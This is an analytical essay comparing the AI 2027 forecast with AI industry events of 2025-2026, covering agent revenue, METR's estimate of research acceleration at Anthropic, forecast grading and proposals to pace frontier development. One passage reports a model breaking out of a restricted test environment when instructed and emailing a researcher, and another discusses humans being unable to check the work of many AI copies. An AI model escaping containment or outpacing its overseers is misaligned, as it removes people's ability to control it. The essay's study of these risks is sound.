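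In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for doing without AI agents and proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might suggest a design for a new model, another write the code and a third test it. AI research consists of tasks, so services could automate more and more of it, including the building of new services, without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage that describes agents as one kind of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a related design called "Scientist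 AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose to agents because agents learn from the results of their own actions, including how to learn better. He expects agents to be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money, so a company that sold only tools would be at a disadvantage even if its customers did not care about autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more simply that companies are making their AIs more agentic because users want it.

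Drexler and Gwern could both be right, because Drexler was writing about what progress requires and Gwern about what wins in competition. If so, companies would build agents that they did not strictly need. Drexler did not expect a world without agents. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

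The early part of AI 2027's research speed-up is compatible with Drexler's view. A superhuman coder, by the definition Schwarz quotes, runs experiments but does not have to think of them or decide which matter most. People could keep those decisions and hand over the coding in bounded pieces. Lifland told AXRP that in the authors' newer model, unlimited coding labour with no improvement in research judgement would speed up software research perhaps 15-fold. This figure is a rough upper limit given from memory, but it suggests a company could gain a great deal from AI that never chose its own research.

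The later part of AI 2027 is harder to reconcile with humans approving the AI's work. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, working at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 15 million people. If OpenBrain had 5,000 researchers, each would have to check the work of the equivalent of 3,000 people. The researchers could either approve only the most important decisions or slow the research to a pace they could follow.

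## What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

### Sales of agents

AI companies have earned at least as much from customers as AI 2027 forecast, though the biggest earner is Anthropic, not OpenAI. Dean predicted that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*), then $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That makes $33.3 billion in nine months, so Anthropic will pass Dean's figure for the year even if its sales stop growing.

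OpenAI is some way behind Anthropic. It told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dean had told his critics that his forecast was for whichever company did best, and that answer has held up for 2026. His forecast of $140 billion for 2027 is still hard to reach. Anthropic would have to earn twice its third-quarter rate throughout the year, and its growth from one quarter to the next has already slowed from 147% to 47%.

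It is harder to tell how much of this money comes from agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in $500 million a year in September 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts it at over $2.5 billion by April. That is about an eighth of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue rate, but it leaves out revenue from businesses that use Anthropic's models in other coding agents. At OpenAI, business customers supplied more than half of revenue in the third quarter, which *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes partly to coding agents. None of these figures shows agents earning two-thirds of revenue, as they did in FutureSearch's route to $100 billion.

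Consumer agents took longer to catch on. OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people used it, much as AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI tried again in September 2026 with agents called Dots, which it offered first to its higher-paying subscribers. The agents can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a prompt, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half. That figure is better evidence that people are curious about agents than that they trust them to do things like spend money.

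Anthropic's finances give it a strong reason to keep selling. Williams reports that it made its first operating profit in the second quarter and held more cash at the end of June than all but two non-bank companies. By the third quarter it was making an operating loss again. It has also committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that.

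### Agents in the companies' own research

The companies have been open about wanting to automate their research. Altman said on a livestream in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. It estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

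Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. The first counts code regardless of how much it mattered, and the second depends on Anthropic's own models to rate who led each piece of work.

Staff surveys measure speed more directly, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast in one survey and 4 times as fast seven months later, in April 2026. A trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) discuss both results in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

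METR staff then spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

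METR's estimate relies mostly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Analyzing the data in other ways gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

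Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is both safety-related and commercial, since slowing down rivals also protects a lead.

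The important number for comparison with AI 2027 is how much of the acceleration AI causes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution alone brings progress to 1.7 times the historical pace, close to what simple arithmetic gives (80% of a 90% increase is 72%), and puts this five months ahead of the scenario. The lead is smaller under the scenario's own rule that algorithms account for half of all progress. By that rule, a total speed-up of 1.7 needs a progress multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be ahead by a couple of months.

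At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would be well behind the AI 2027 timeline, not ahead of it. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds up its progress by a factor of 1.24. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets that speed-up from Agent-1 in early 2026.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the unpublished version, Anthropic conceded that the speed-up might plausibly have passed twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator. However, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

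The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's evaluators agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

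There is much less evidence on how companies divide their computing power. Dean's forecast gives 28% to customers in 2026, but outsiders don't have the audited breakdown needed to test it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example disclosure with 19% for customers and 64% for research into more capable models, but those numbers are invented, so they can't confirm the forecast.

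### Mythos and the question of withholding

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, which were to use it for cyber defence. This is the closest real case to OpenBrain keeping Agent-2 for itself. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. When researchers put it in a restricted environment and told it to try to break out, it did, and emailed one of them.

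FutureSearch compared this with the line in AI 2027 about keeping the model internal, and predicted that leading companies would increasingly withhold their best models. Two months later, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never sells Agent-2, and its customers wait until July 2027 for the smaller Agent-3-mini.

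Safety explains Anthropic's behaviour better than it explains OpenBrain's. The danger was specific, the restricted release gave defenders time to fix their software, and the general release came with safeguards against the same danger. Commercial reasons help explain why the wait was short. The head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities thought rivals might match Mythos in six to eighteen months, so they were unlikely to catch up during a two-month delay. But given its computing bills, Anthropic could hardly leave its best product unsold for long.

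Research is the most important motive in AI 2027, but the real-world evidence for it is indirect. Lifland and colleagues adjust the April staff survey to account for Mythos being unusually capable, which suggests that Anthropic's engineers were already using it. If so, the company got the research benefit while most customers waited. But it would have got the same benefit if it had also sold the model, unless customers would have been using chips that researchers needed, which nobody has shown.

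A close race also makes it harder for a company to withhold a model for long. AI 2027 put the gap between the top American companies at three to nine months. In early 2026, AI Futures checked this against reality and estimated the gap at zero to two months.

### The authors' grades and revised dates

That check was part of a wider grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025. AI 2027's forecasters gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The average by category was about 0.65. Revenue was slightly ahead, and computing power was mostly on schedule. Scores on a well-known coding benchmark were far behind. The story had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind, largely because the forecasters now think it started from a lower level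 than they had assumed.

In AI 2027, rapid takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. A revised estimate that also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff puts it in mid-2028.

The average depends heavily on how it is calculated. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the authors reasonably preferred to average by category. Still, they chose the measures, categories and weights for their own predictions, and graded the looser claims themselves. They judged the passage about coding agents taking instructions over Slack "fairly accurate" in spirit, though they doubted that much of the work went through Slack. They publish the spreadsheet and report their misses, so an outsider could regrade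 the predictions. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have changed much more than their grades. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 by April and to November 2027 by August. In August, Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with them, gave January 2029, and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland was very uncertain, with a 90th percentile of 2070.

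After METR's report, all of the update's authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Most of their several methods for estimating the new dates point to 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the methods start from METR's estimates or Anthropic's own figures. The authors name METR's report as their biggest single source, and most of the evidence behind that report is secret.

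FutureSearch shifted its forecast to 2031 in April, well before METR's visit. Schwarz was struck by how closely events had followed the story, including the Pentagon's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He admitted he couldn't measure how many of its details had come true, and he still thought superhuman coders were unlikely by March 2027. A one-year change seems about right for that kind of evidence.

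### Attempts to slow the race

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They went to the government rather than asking their own employers to stop, which suggests that they didn't think one company could do much alone.

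In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

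The waiting period addresses the central problem in AI 2027 because it restricts a company's own use of its models. Anthropic showed with Mythos that a company can delay a sale by itself, but delaying research would set it back much more. If the leading company is at most two months ahead, it would lose its whole lead by waiting 60 to 90 days on its own. At METR's central estimate, it would give up four to six months of progress at the old pace. The leader would lose far less under a law that made everyone wait, which may be one reason a leading company can support such a law.

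A rule to slow AI development needs a way to catch companies that break it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they use their computing power and let outside auditors check. Otherwise a company could agree to slow down but secretly continue on undisclosed chips. Audits would also let a company that did slow down prove it to its rivals.

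Larsen and Dean propose going further by limiting research into more capable models to 15% of computing power from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. Companies could use many of the freed chips to serve customers, which would give them something to sell in return for doing less research. In the proposal's example, the share of computing power used for customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company would still need its rivals to accept the same limit, or they would soon have the better product.

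Extra safety research could also use chips that would otherwise serve customers. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving chips to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the danger. It also assumes a regulator, whereas a company that did this alone would lose customers to a competitor.

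*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) follows *AI 2027* with a response to the AI race. It describes a world that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In this scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Companies would then have much less to gain from automating research, since they could no longer keep their agents' discoveries to themselves.

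The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* starts from the expectation that the company that wins the race won't have much of a lead or slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk. A country may have more room to slow down than a company. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US has that room because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

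Governments may not choose this deal. Tóth Csaba, a reader who admired the plan, pointed out that a government convinced of the danger might take over the AI companies instead, and he doubted that it would leave superintelligence in private hands.
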